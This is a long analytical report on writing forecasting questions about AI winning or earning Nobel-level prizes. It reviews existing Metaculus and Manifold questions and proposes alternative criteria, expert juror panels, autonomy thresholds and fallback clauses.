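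Hell's argument therefore counts against AI only to the extent that AI can't tell which of its results matter, and this is changing. It counts more heavily against a badly drafted criterion. An AI might list 40,000 possible superconductors, and a physicist might test them for ten years before finding the one that works at room temperature. A criterion that only requires an AI to have "produced" a Nobel-level discovery might count this as a success, although the AI gave no hint that this entry was special and most of the credit should go to the physicist. The autonomy condition has to exclude such cases. Raising the significance threshold wouldn't exclude this one, because the discovery would be as important as any in physics.

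### Scrutiny that no AI company controls

Despite these faults, the prizes offer expert scrutiny that no AI company controls. In each science, a Nobel committee of three to five people assesses the candidates, and the prize-awarding body can add outside experts. The Nobel Foundation pays for this work. A company can't nominate itself or appeal if it loses.

The October release had much less of this protection. OpenAI chose the problems, ran the model and published the results, with the prompts for only ten of them. Leech and colleagues report that the proofs cover 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) explains that language models, including OpenAI's, produced this ranking by comparing the problems in pairs, and that it is "not an expert consensus." Lean can check whether a proof is correct without anyone having to trust OpenAI,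 but it can't show whether the theorem matters.

The Nobel committees aren't fully insulated from AI companies. Laureates who work for these companies can nominate, and the 50-year secrecy rule protects a committee but would also hide any pressure on it. The experts may also come to rely on AI to assess work that is too long or too difficult for them to check alone. Even so, a committee is a better judge than a company trying to sell shares, because it has its own money and could lose a reputation built over more than a century.

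This independence is most valuable for prizes the committees have already awarded. No AI company influenced the prizes for insulin or the radiation from the Big Bang, and none can change them now. If a criterion compares an AI's discovery with named past prizes, the standard stays fixed and the limit of six works a year doesn't matter. But someone other than the Nobel committees has to make the comparison, because the committees don't judge discoveries on request.

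## How existing forecast questions have used prizes

Forecasters were asking questions about AI and prizes well before the proofs of autumn 2026, mostly on Metaculus and Manifold, and both sites have had trouble with prizes. On Metaculus, people submit probabilities and the site combines them into a community forecast. On Manifold, they trade with play money, and the price of a question serves as its probability. *Long list of AI questions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts the explicit and rigorous questions wanted on Metaculus with the "anything goes" attitude on Manifold.

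### An AI laureate by 2039

Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Nobel prize for the first time?* (2022) has the simplest literal criterion in its title. With 67 forecasters, the median was December 2045, and the chance that no AI would win before 2200 was 18.7%. With 69 forecasters, the median was June 2039 and the chance was 13.6%. Both figures were the same in June 2026, when there were 70 forecasters and half of the probability lay between November 2029 and 2081.

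At another time, the median was December 2041, also with 70 forecasters. That figure appears in a list of similar questions beside the Metaculus question *When will a Nobel Prize be awarded for COVID19-related accomplishments?*, by the user citizen (2021). The list gives the title and the median but no resolution criteria, and many people who come across the forecast probably see nothing else.

The question's title alone does not specify whether an award to the AI's developer counts, or what happens if the Nobel Foundation closes before the question is due to resolve in 2200.

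### Questions about named winners

A prize question is much easier to resolve when it names people. Metaculus and Manifold each had a question titled *Will the creators of any iteration of AlphaFold win a Nobel Prize*. The Metaculus question had a deadline of 2030 and resolved as yes because Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won in 2024. The Manifold question requires the official Nobel website to list the creators as winners "in any category" by the end of 2029, and the award must be "specifically for their contributions" to AlphaFold. When one trader asked whether a Nobel for other work, such as a book, would count, another quoted the clause about contributions, and the first agreed that it was clear.

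Everyone knew which people and which work the question meant. A strict reader could still have objected that most of AlphaFold2's 34 authors didn't win, or that the Nobel citation doesn't name the program.

Manifold's traders put the chance at 43% after the release of AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, a few months before the announcement. The question was a good test of whether they could predict the Academy's decision, but not of whether AI can make discoveries.

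Questions about the peace prize deal with shared awards more carefully. Good Judgment Open's *Will Donald Trump win a Nobel Peace Prize in 2026?* (2025) counts a shared prize "so long as Trump is one of the named winners." Under the same rule, an AI that shared a prize with two chemists would count as having won it if the AI was a named winner.

Accrue's *Nobel Peace Prize Winner 2026* market can pay out on only one winner, so it has a ranking in case several share the prize. Five men come first, in a fixed order from Trump to Elon Musk. After them, listed people rank above listed organisations. If a market on the chemistry prize copied this rule and an AI company shared the award with a chemist, the market would pay out on the chemist.

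Accrue's market also has a fallback clause, a sentence specifying how a question resolves if the prize ends, changes its rules or is declined. The market resolves to "Other" if there is no official announcement about the 2026 prize by 31 March 2027.

Even when the winners are obviously eligible, the date of a prize is hard to predict. In 2021, 30 people answered citizen's question about when a Nobel would go to work related to COVID-19, and their median forecast was August 2027. The researchers behind mRNA vaccines won the medicine prize almost four years earlier, in October 2023.

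### The Loebner Prize

A forecast question can also stay open after its prize has ended. In 1990 Hugh Loebner launched an annual Turing test, in which judges exchanged typed messages with both a program and a person. The most human-like program won a bronze medal every year, however bad it was, so "An AI wins a Loebner medal" would have been a useless milestone. A chatbot called Mitsuku won five times, but *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues from the transcripts of its 2018 win that it was nowhere near fooling the judges.

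The silver medal was much harder to win. It came with $25,000 for the first program that could pass for a human in typed conversation, and no program ever won it.

Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* opened on 24 September 2021. BBC's *Robot Bores* had already called the contest "now defunct" in November 2020. The last edition, in 2019, had dropped the Turing test, and visitors knew they were talking to bots. So nobody could have won the silver medal while the question was open unless someone revived the contest.

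The five forecasters evidently didn't know this. Their median was July 2031, and they gave only a 0.5% chance to dates after 2100 but a 10.4% chance to a program winning before 20 October 2021, less than four weeks after the question opened. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous, almost certainly because the contest no longer existed. An ambiguous resolution cancels the scores, so a forecaster who had read the BBC article and put all their probability on "after 2100" would have gained nothing. A fallback clause would have avoided the ambiguous resolution.

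AI has since become good enough at conversation to make a silver medal worth competing for. Traders on Manifold's *AGI When?* cite a five-minute test in which judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, for the human 73% of the time. In the Loebner final, four judges each questioned a program and a person for 25 minutes, and the program had to fool at least half of them. If GPT-4.5 still fooled each judge 73% of the time, it would succeed in about 94% of finals. But a judge with 25 minutes can find a weak point and keep pressing on it, so GPT-4.5 would probably fool judges less often.

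The silver medal wasn't an ideal standard even while the contest existed. If a program were indistinguishable from a person, so that each judge could only guess, it would fool at least two of four judges 11 times in 16 and miss the medal by chance the other 31% of the time. The contest also rewarded programs for hiding what they knew. Steve Worswick, who created Mitsuku, pointed out that a program that gives the exact population of Norway doesn't seem very human, because most people don't know it.

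Other questions still use the silver standard. A Metaculus question asks when the first "weakly general" AI will appear, and one of its four conditions is passing a Turing test equivalent to the Loebner silver. The question doesn't depend on the contest, so it was still open in mid-2026, with a median forecast of 23 June 2028. The disadvantage is that someone has to decide which tests are equivalent. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* closed at 60% with 791 forecasters, and the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 40% to 75%.

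### Nobel-worthy work without the Nobel

Manifold's *AI: Major scientific discovery by 2030* requires work equivalent in standard to a Nobel-winning discovery ("Nobel Prize worth work in a legitimate field"). It excludes obscure theorems and technical tasks such as managing a fusion reactor. The market price was 86%, with 49 traders.

Many of the comments are about whether AlphaFold had already met the criterion. One trader argued that its $3 million Breakthrough Prize put it at roughly Nobel level. Another thought the question should perhaps already have resolved as yes. A third suggested counting AlphaFold once the separate market on a Nobel for its creators stayed above 95%. Traders in that market would then have determined how this question resolved.

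This dispute makes the 86% hard to interpret, because some of it may be the chance that an old result counts. The table shows how much difference this makes, using illustrative values in the left column. The right column gives the chance of a new discovery, given that AlphaFold doesn't count, that would produce a price of 86%.

| Chance that AlphaFold counts | Implied chance of a new discovery by 2030 |
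|---|---|
| 0% | 86% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 80% | 30% |

The 2024 chemistry prize doesn't settle the argument, because the question's title doesn't make clear whether AI has to make the discovery or can itself be the discovery. The Riemann proof is also hard to classify, because the theorem is well known but mathematics has no Nobel Prize.

A bet between the AI critic Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, is worded more carefully. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 2024) lists tasks for AI to perform by that date. One is to "come up with paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries" with "little or no human involvement." This autonomy condition would exclude AlphaFold. "Paradigm-shifting" sets a higher threshold for significance than the Nobel committees use, because many winning discoveries changed only a specialised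 field.

On the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. That figure covers the whole list of tasks, so it doesn't show how likely they thought the Nobel task was.

A question about whether a problem has been solved can resolve years earlier than one about whether the prize has been awarded. One option in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026* (2025) was that someone would solve an open Millennium Prize problem with "some AI assistance." On any ordinary reading, this came true in September, when OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, and again in November with the Riemann hypothesis. A question about the Clay institute's $1 million prize could not resolve until late 2028 at the earliest. However, "some AI assistance" is a very weak autonomy condition, which a mathematician might meet just by asking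 a chatbot to tidy the references.

An equivalent standard is easiest to apply when the prize depends on a score. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* concerns a contest for school students, which an AI can't officially enter. Traders discussed whether the "technical capability" to win gold was enough. One thought it fair to give a new model the latest problems, as long as it hadn't seen them. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored high enough for gold, and few people cared that neither was a registered contestant. The Olympiad has new problems every year and a published cut-off for each medal, while the Nobel committees have no such cut-off.

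### Separating capability from eligibility

Leaving aside an award for minor work, a literal criterion requires two things to happen. An AI has to make a worthy discovery, and a prize-awarding body then has to accept an AI as a candidate and choose it. The forecast is the product of the two chances:

P(AI laureate by 2040) = P(worthy AI discovery by 2040) × P(the rules then admit an AI and it wins by 2040)

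The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates.

| Forecaster | Worthy AI discovery by 2040 | Rules then admit an AI and it wins | AI laureate by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 3% | 2.7% |
| B | 50% | 3% | 1.5% |
| C | 45% | 6% | 2.7% |

A and B disagree sharply about AI, but their forecasts differ by only 1.2 percentage points. A and C give the same forecast, although A thinks a worthy discovery is twice as likely as C does. A reader can't tell from the last column alone what any of them expects AI to be able to do.

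The outcome wouldn't settle their disagreement either. If 2040 ended without an AI laureate and A had no other evidence, A should lower the chance that AI had made a worthy discovery from 90% to 89.7%.

One objection is that the two chances aren't independent. If AI made most of the important discoveries in physics, the Academy would have a strong reason to seek a rule change and a better legal case for one. Forecaster A might expect this and raise the second figure from 3% to 20%. A's forecast on the literal question would then be 18%, well above B's 1.5%, and the difference would reflect their views of AI, but mostly their views on whether AI will dominate science. A single great discovery in 2031 would put much less pressure on the Academy, and the rule change and the committee's evaluation would both have to be finished by 2040.

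Doubts about eligibility can lower a forecast even when the winners would be human. Manifold's *Will a Nobel prize be awarded for the invention of AGI*, which had a deadline of 2050, traded at 27%. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the mental work that people can. One trader listed the five prizes and asked which of them could go to the inventor of AGI. Another replied, "Any of them really." A trader might settle on 27% because they doubt that anyone will invent AGI by 2050, or because they are sure someone will but can't find a suitable prize category.

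### If forecasters read the title loosely

Forecasters might reply that they read such titles as shorthand for an AI doing work good enough to win. Journalists use the same shorthand. The headline in Scientific American is about whether AI will win "its own Nobel", while the line below it is about a "prizeworthy" discovery. When Grove asked laureates whether an AI could win, they talked mostly about what AI can do and said little about the rules.

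The Metaculus forecast also makes more sense on a loose reading, as a forecast of when AI will do Nobel-worthy science. It then looks reasonable and perhaps too cautious. As a forecast of what the prize committees will do, it is very hard to believe. Its median is June 2039, so a literal reader would have to accept at least a 50% chance that a prize-awarding body will name an AI as a winner within 13 years, even if a worthy AI discovery were certain. The early end of the forecast is stranger still, because in June 2026 it gave a 25% chance of an AI laureate by 27 November 2029. Only four rounds of prizes fell in that period, and the 2026 science prizes have since gone to people.

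Some of the 70 forecasters probably read the title literally. Their 13.6% chance of no AI laureate before 2200 is hard to explain by doubts about AI alone, although some may expect the Nobel Prize or civilisation to end first. Experienced forecasters also have good reason to care about exact wording. *Mantic Monday*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, records the slang word "rulescuck" for someone who predicts an event correctly but loses the bet on a technicality.

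If forecasters read the title differently, the median may be a date that none of them expects. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that six in ten read it loosely and give an 80% chance by June 2039, while the other four read it literally and give 2%. The combined chance is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 49%, so the median is almost exactly Metaculus's date. But the loose readers expect the discovery well before 2039, and the literal readers expect the award long afterwards, if at all.

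Changes in the median are just as hard to interpret. The median moved six and a half years earlier, from December 2045 to June 2039, while the number of forecasters rose from 67 to 69. Faster progress in AI is a plausible reason, but the same shift could have happened because a few forecasters switched to a looser reading of the question.

A question's criteria can also be looser than its title. Metaculus has a question about when the first general AI system will appear, and Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* asks whether a system could meet its criteria without deserving the name. Seven traders put the chance at 76%. The Nobel question's title is probably stricter than what many forecasters have in mind. If Metaculus required the award to name the AI itself, the median forecast would probably move decades later without anyone changing their mind about what AI can do.

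## Writing a criterion that can be met

A drafter repairing the Metaculus question has to decide what must happen, who judges the discovery's importance, how much of the work the AI must have done, which date counts, and what to do if something goes wrong. The drafter has to put all of this in writing before the discovery, because afterwards both sides of a bet know which answer suits them.

"Nominated for a Nobel Prize" won't work as a criterion because the prize-awarding bodies keep nominations secret for at least 50 years. If a professor nominated an AI in 2039 and announced it, outsiders still couldn't confirm the nomination before 2089.

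### Five wordings

The wordings below all use 31 December 2040 as the deadline. "AI system" covers any number of models or agents working together.

> Wording A: This question resolves yes if, by 31 December 2040, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences or the Nobel Assembly names an AI system as a winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, chemistry, or physiology or medicine. The official announcement must name the system itself. A prize for its developer, or for an organisation that runs it, does not count.

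Anyone can check Wording A in a minute, without a panel. But the answer depends mostly on whether the prize-awarding bodies change their rules. This wording suits a forecaster who wants to know how institutions will treat AI, but it is a weak measure of what AI can do.

> Wording B: This question resolves yes if, by 31 December 2040, one or more people win a Nobel Prize in physics, chemistry, or physiology or medicine for a finding that the official citation, press release or scientific background credits mainly to an AI system. A prize for building an AI system does not count. A statement that people made the finding with an AI's help does not count either.

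Wording B leaves the judgement of importance to the Nobel committees and avoids the question of whether a machine can be a laureate. Its weakness is that a committee has to justify giving the prize to the human winners, which becomes harder the more its documents credit an AI. The committee therefore has a reason to describe the AI as a tool, even if the AI did most of the work. A yes under B would be very convincing evidence that AI had made a major discovery, but a no would be little evidence that it hadn't.

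B is also slow. Omar Yaghi told Grove that AI won't much shorten the wait for a Nobel, so a great AI discovery made in 2032 could easily win its prize too late to count.

> Wording C: This question resolves yes if an AI system makes a discovery in physics, chemistry, or physiology or medicine that meets the autonomy condition and is published by 31 December 2040. By 31 December 2045, at least six of nine jurors must also find it at least as important as two of the ten benchmark prizes for its field. The jurors ignore all rules about who may receive a prize, how many people may share it and how many discoveries it can honour in a year.

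The drafter picks ten benchmarks at random from the Nobel Prizes awarded in the same field between 1981 and 2020. Because these benchmarks are fixed, the standard can't rise if AI makes great discoveries common.

Even a rule requiring the discovery to match only two of the ten benchmarks would exclude some real prizewinners. If the jurors secretly received a real prizewinning discovery from the same period, it would be equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the ranking, so it would match or beat at least two benchmarks nine times in eleven, or 82% of the time. If the rule required five, only 55% of real winners would pass.

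Wording C directly addresses what most people want to know, but it requires a panel, which somebody has to recruit, pay and defend against complaints from the losing side.

> Wording D: This question resolves yes if, by 31 December 2040, the Breakthrough Prize Foundation awards its prize in fundamental physics or the life sciences for a discovery that meets the autonomy condition. The winners may be people or collaborations, and the foundation does not have to name the AI system.

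The Breakthrough Prize can be quick. It honoured AlphaFold two years before the Nobel committee did, and LIGO within months of announcing its detection of gravitational waves. Because whole teams can win, the foundation never has to decide which three people were most important.

However, a discovery that needed a thousand people will probably fail the autonomy condition, since many of them will have contributed ideas. D is therefore most useful for small teams, which could win most other prizes anyway. The judges are also less independent of the AI industry than the Nobel committees. Technology billionaires fund the prize, and two Google DeepMind scientists sit on the current life sciences committee.

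> Wording E: This question resolves yes if an AI system solves a problem that was unsolved when the question opened and for which an independent body was then offering at least $1 million. The solution must meet the autonomy condition and answer the problem as officially described on the opening date. It must be published by 31 December 2040, and experts must accept it by 31 December 2045. The body does not have to pay anyone.

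E's best feature is that somebody has already judged the problem's importance. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose its seven problems in 2000, long before it could have had any AI system in mind.

The reference to the official description matters because an AI may solve a problem in an unexpected way. Howlett explains in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that the Navier-Stokes solution exploits the "forcing" term, which represents an outside push on the fluid. The official problem includes this term, but most experts leave it out because they assumed it made no difference. A mathematician who cares about the version without forcing could reasonably say that the main question is still open. Under E, the official version determines whether the problem has been solved. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, told Quanta Magazine in *AI Has Solved One of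 Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that he was thrilled the problem was solved.

The official rules also treat counterexamples differently depending on the problem. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules, an answer in either direction can win the prize for Navier-Stokes or P versus NP. For the other problems, a counterexample might show only that the problem needs to be restated slightly. The institute can then pay the author a small sum from other funds, and E should exclude that payment.

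"Experts must accept it" needs a definition too. The institute now wants "rigorous human understanding" of the Riemann proof, which could take years. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was pleased by the news but found it a bit of a shame that no human fully understands the proof, according to 부산일보's *AI가 푼 리만 가설, 상금 13억 원 누가 받나* (2026). A forecast about AI doesn't have to wait for that understanding. For a proof in Lean, E could define acceptance as requiring that two independent checkers pass the proof and three outside mathematicians confirm that the formal statement matches the official problem.

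Wording E is the best of the five for mathematics. It works badly for the laboratory sciences, which have few clearly stated problems that carry a large standing prize. Wording C is better there if the panel is good.

### Designing the panel for Wording C

Panels on forecasting sites are usually small. Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* has three judges, agreed in advance, who will review the top 20 AI research papers of December 2026. A $1,000 side bet depends on their votes. Marcus and Brundage leave the number of judges open but must agree on who they are. Their judges have broad discretion, can consult anyone they like and may take months to decide.

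The Marcus and Brundage panel also has to decide whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost, even if no AI has attempted it. Marcus and Brundage suggest about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. Judging feasibility makes sense for writing an obituary, but nobody can show that an AI could have made a Nobel-level discovery that it hasn't made. C therefore requires an actual discovery. It also has no limit on cost, because a high cost doesn't make a proof less important. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing for the Navier-Stokes proof at several million dollars.

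It is unclear how often experts would agree about which work is prize-level. The Nobel committees would have the best evidence, but the Nobel Foundation's statutes forbid them to record differences of opinion about a decision. A drafter shouldn't assume that nine eminent scientists will apply the same standard, so the panel needs testing before it votes on anything that matters.

Seven of the jurors should work in the field of the discovery and two in neighbouring fields that use its results. Including a few former members of Nobel committees would help, since they know how the standard works in practice. Jurors should not have received pay, shares or research money from an AI company in the past five years, and no more than two should come from the same institution.

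The drafter and someone who disagrees with the drafter about AI could choose the jurors together. Each would propose 15 scientists and strike five from the other's list, and they would draw nine jurors and three reserves by lot from the remaining 20. They should repeat this every five years, because some of the scientists they choose in 2026 will have died or joined an AI company by 2045.

Two editors with no stake in the outcome write a file of about 40 pages on the discovery. It describes what scientists knew before, what the discovery added, who has confirmed it and what others have done with it since. A paid critic contributes the best case against it. The jurors also read a short account of each benchmark prize, ending at the year of the award. Otherwise they would compare a discovery from 2038 with one whose consequences they have watched for half a century.

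Bengt Nordén's questions about usefulness, impact and new science can guide the jurors, but they shouldn't be requirements, since some prizewinning physics would fail them.

Ideally the jurors wouldn't know that an AI was involved, because some would be too impressed by a machine's discovery and others would be reluctant to admit that a machine could make one. The file can leave out how the scientists reached the result, and the editors can mix this file with files on two recent discoveries that people made without much AI. Jurors will still recognise a discovery that has been on the front page. After voting, each juror should write down whether they recognised the discovery, and the panel should publish the votes of the two groups separately.

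Hiding the AI from the jurors also means they can't judge how much of the work it did. A separate group of three examiners should apply the autonomy condition, without discussing it with the jurors.

### Calibrating the jurors

Before the panel sees a real case, it should judge 20 old discoveries, ten that won a Nobel Prize and ten that a committee considered but never honoured. The ten that did not win can come from 1976 or earlier, where the 50-year secrecy period on the records has ended. Two historians of science should remove any of these that everybody now regards as scandalous omissions. They should also avoid famous winners, since a juror who recognises the structure of DNA could simply remember that it won.

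A drafter can learn very little about one juror from ten losing discoveries. A juror who wrongly approves 20% of unworthy cases would still judge all ten correctly about 11% of the time. The nine jurors together provide 90 judgements, which give a much better estimate of their average error rate.

The test can also detect shared bias. If each juror independently makes mistakes 20% of the time, there is only a 3% chance that six or more of them will approve the same loser in any of the ten cases. If that happens, they probably share a blind spot. The drafter should then rewrite the files, replace some jurors or require seven votes.

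### How often nine jurors get it wrong

The chance that at least six of nine independent jurors approve a case is

P = Σ C(9, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 9,

where p is the chance that any one juror approves it and C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors from nine. If the case is unworthy and p is 20%, most of the risk comes from exactly six mistaken votes. There are 84 ways to choose the six, and each has a probability of 0.2⁶ × 0.8³, which gives 0.28% in total. Adding the cases with seven, eight and nine votes brings this to 0.31%.

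The next table compares different panels, assuming that each juror approves 20% of unworthy cases and 80% of worthy ones.

| Votes needed | Approves an unworthy case | Approves a worthy case |
|---|---|---|
| One juror alone | 20% | 80% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 89.6% |
| Five of nine | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Six of nine | 0.3% | 91.4% |
| Seven of nine | 0.03% | 73.8% |

Requiring six votes is a good compromise. A panel of three, like Manifold's, would approve one unworthy case in ten, while requiring seven votes would reject a quarter of the worthy cases.

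Even a 0.3% chance of approving an unworthy submission adds up if people can submit as many discoveries as they like. With ten unworthy submissions a year for ten years, the panel would have a 26% chance of approving at least one. A limit of two a year would reduce this to 6%.

The calculation depends on the jurors making their mistakes independently, which is hard to arrange because they read the same file and newspapers and may have trained in the same few laboratories. In the table below, all nine jurors vote identically in some share of cases and independently in the rest. Each juror is as accurate as before. The last column assumes that one submission in 20 is worthy.

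| Cases in which all nine vote as one | Approves an unworthy case | Approves a worthy case | Chance that an approved discovery is worthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 91% | 94% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 90% | 68% |
| 25% | 5.2% | 89% | 47% |
| 50% | 10.2% | 86% | 31% |
| All | 20% | 80% | 17% |

If the jurors vote as one in only a quarter of cases, an approved discovery is more likely to be unworthy than worthy.

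Jurors don't have to vote as a block for this to happen. Suppose a quarter of unworthy discoveries get so much publicity that each juror approves them 65% of the time, while each juror approves the others only 5% of the time. Each juror still approves 20% of unworthy cases on average, but the panel now approves about 15% of them, 50 times as many as before.

AI assistants are another likely source of shared bias, since busy jurors may ask the same model to summarise the file. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had three AI agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolve 1,499 forecast questions. The two agents with identical instructions disagreed with each other on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the third, which had different instructions, on 100 or more. All three tended to accept search results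 without checking the source, and on their own they would have annulled no questions. The five annulments came from a tiebreaker that ran on a different company's model.

These agents were resolving news questions, so the figures don't carry over to scientists. But they are a good reason to choose jurors who differ from each other and to forbid them to rely on the same assistant. The jurors should also vote in writing before they talk, because discussion can correct a misunderstanding but also lets one confident chemist sway five colleagues. If the jurors vote again after the discussion, the panel should publish both results with its reasons.

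### How much of the work the AI must have done

A drafter can borrow the scale of autonomy in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which has six levels, from 0, where AI is an ordinary computing tool, to 5. At level 3, people fix the question and the range of experiments, and the system chooses experiments within that range and runs them. At level 4, people set only a broad domain, and the system forms its own subsidiary questions and hypotheses, tests them and reports its conclusions. The scale measures how much people intervene, not how important the results are. Wording C also keeps the two separate, by using two groups of judges.

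A level on a scale is still too vague to settle a bet, so the condition needs thresholds:

> Under the autonomy condition, people may choose the field or the problem, supply published knowledge, data and equipment, and carry out physical work that the AI system specifies. The system must propose the main idea, design at least 90% of any experiments, and rank the finding among its ten best results before anyone else tests it. Until the finding is complete, people may make no more than three suggestions about hypotheses or methods, none of which may supply the main idea. Three examiners with no stake in the developer must confirm from complete logs that these requirements were met.

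This falls between levels 3 and 4, because people may choose the exact problem but not the method. Yolanda Gil told Scientific American that an AI scientist would also have to decide which questions to answer. A drafter who agrees with her can delete the words "or the problem".

The figures 90%, ten and three are somewhat arbitrary, and others would work as well if both sides accepted them in advance. The limit of ten results excludes an AI that lists thousands of possible superconductors and leaves people to find the right one. The criterion sets no threshold for the share of a proof that the AI wrote, because an AI can easily write hundreds of thousands of routine steps around somebody else's idea.

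Counting hours would be just as misleading. According to Daily Baltic, Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude for about six weeks and said he had proposed the initial strategic vision. Whether that vision was the main idea matters far more than how long he worked.

The "main idea" is the hardest part of the condition to judge, but examiners can test it in a way they couldn't with human scientists. They can rerun the same version of the AI without the person's suggestion. If it succeeds in at least one of three attempts, the suggestion wasn't essential. The developer has to keep the original version, since a later one may have been trained on the published answer. At several million dollars per attempt, the examiners might have to settle for a single rerun.

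The condition allows the AI to use everything in print. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) describes several kinds of autonomous discovery, which differ in how much existing mathematics the system receives. A hypothetical "MathZero", at one extreme, would start with only the foundations and have to rediscover everything else. Requiring that for a prize would be unfair, because human laureates also build on other people's papers. OpenAI's agents relied heavily on the published methods of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whom Fefferman called the heroes of the story. Under this condition, that reliance doesn't count against the AI.

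A tip about an unpublished method should count as one of the three suggestions, and the examiners should ask whether it supplied the main idea. A rumour that somebody else had solved the problem shouldn't count, although it gives a company reason to think that spending millions of dollars on computing may be worthwhile. OpenAI denied Tristan Buckmaster's allegations about his method but admitted, according to Quanta Magazine, that rumours of a solution had inspired its work.

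Finally, somebody other than the developer has to read the logs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, marks the systems whose level of autonomy is supported only by their authors' claims. It also notes that a system can carry out research tasks without exercising scientific judgement. If a company refuses to show its logs to the examiners, the discovery should fail the condition. This is harsh on a company with real secrets to protect, but without this rule a company could win the bet by asserting that nobody had helped.

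Manifold's question about AI research uses a simpler test. The judges ask whether an agent did everything from reading the literature onwards after people gave it one high-level goal. This test is easy to understand, but a single helpful message halfway through would raise doubts about the result.

### Which date counts

OpenAI's agents reached their Navier-Stokes result on 5 September 2026, as 王 (2026) reports in *OpenAI称破解数学“千禧年难题”*. The company announced it on 8 September, the Clay Mathematics Institute acknowledged the announcement on 11 September, and any payment is years away. The answer to whether AI will solve the problem by a certain day could therefore depend on which of these events counts as solving it.

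The date of publication is the best choice because it is usually close to the date of the discovery, and outsiders can check it without relying on a company's records. "Publication" should mean that the full proof or the data are available for others to examine. The mathematician Terence Tao complained in September that he was tired of mathematics by press release and social media, and a press release shouldn't count as publication in a bet either.

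The jurors need more time after a discovery is published. Yaghi said that even an immediate answer to a 30-year-old question might turn out to be "a flash in the pan." C therefore gives them until the end of 2045 to judge a discovery published by the end of 2040, and they shouldn't vote until it has been public for two years. Five years is still short by Nobel standards, so the jurors will miss discoveries whose importance becomes clear later. A longer period would catch more of them, but few forecasters want to wait until 2060 to learn whether they were right.

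### If something goes wrong

Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse and colleagues. In a sample of 100 questions that their system wrote, a human expert found three that needed annulling, all because the answer's source was missing. A US government shutdown had stopped one set of data, and the other two sources never published the figures the questions required. A prize can also disappear, as the Loebner contest did. The table gives a fallback clause for each of the most likely problems.

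| Problem | Wordings A, B and D | Wordings C and E |
|---|---|---|
| The prize ends | Resolves no, unless a qualifying award came first | No effect |
| The prize changes its rules | The new rules apply, but a new category does not count | The benchmarks and official problem descriptions stay as they were on the opening date |
| The winner declines | Counts as an award | No effect |
| The prize body gives a machine an honorary award | Does not count | No effect |
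| A winner gives the medal to an AI | Does not count | No effect |
| Experts find a serious error | Resolves yes only if the award stands at the deadline | Resolves no if they find it before the final decision |
| Jurors resign and no reserves remain | No effect | For C, five votes of seven are enough, but a smaller panel annuls the question |

A resolves as no if the Nobel Foundation closes. Some forecasters will think this unfair, and annulling the question would be more lenient, but then nobody would have a reason to check whether the prize was likely to continue. If the seven jurors voted independently, the panel would approve 0.5% of unworthy cases and 85% of worthy ones.

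The Clay institute is free to rewrite its prize rules, and it may do so. 부산일보 reports that Martin Bridson told the BBC the rules date from before the age of AI. A new rule about payment would make no difference under E.

The clause on declined prizes exists because of Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture but refused both the Fields Medal and the Clay institute's $1 million prize. He said of the medal that his task was to solve problems, according to Daily Baltic. Neither refusal had anything to do with whether the proof was correct or important. If an AI had produced the proof and its operator had refused both prizes, a criterion that required somebody to accept a prize would not have been met, even though nobody doubted the discovery.

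OpenAI's decision not to seek the Navier-Stokes money is a different kind of refusal, because the institute hasn't offered the money. The company said it wanted recognition for its models instead. The decision doesn't matter under E. Under B or D, however, a candidate who privately asked a committee to leave them out would prevent a yes answer, and outsiders might never hear about the request.

If the Academy named an AI as a laureate, the AI or its developer might decline the prize. Wording A should still count this as a win, because the Academy would already have made its decision.

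Wording A is probably most likely to go wrong if a machine receives an honorary award. The Academy could give an AI a special diploma on the prize's anniversary, and many headlines would call it a Nobel. Someone could also set up a separate prize for AI scientists. Scientific American reports that people at meetings of the Nobel Turing Challenge have discussed how to fund one. Wording A should therefore require the AI to win one of the three existing science prizes on the same terms as a human laureate.

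The clause on gifts is based on the Nobel Foundation's statement, reported by News First, that laureates can't pass their prizes on. It keeps the two sides from arguing over whether a donated medal meets the criterion.

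## Testing the wordings on real discoveries

Applying a wording to discoveries that people have already argued about can reveal its faults before anyone bets on it. The table does this for Wordings A to E. AlphaFold and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis are familiar from earlier in the report. In the other two real cases, both from 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points, and Anthropic's Claude agents found an odd group of genes in viruses. The last case is a hypothetical cure that an AI discovers with no human co-discoverer.

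Suppose all five questions opened on 1 January 2026. Each verdict is the one a judge should give on 5 December 2026 for the real cases, and at the end of 2036 for the cure. "No" means the discovery can't meet the wording under present rules. "Not yet" means it still could before the deadline, and "disputed" means fair-minded judges could read the existing evidence either way.

| Case | A | B | C | D | E | What decides it |
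|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
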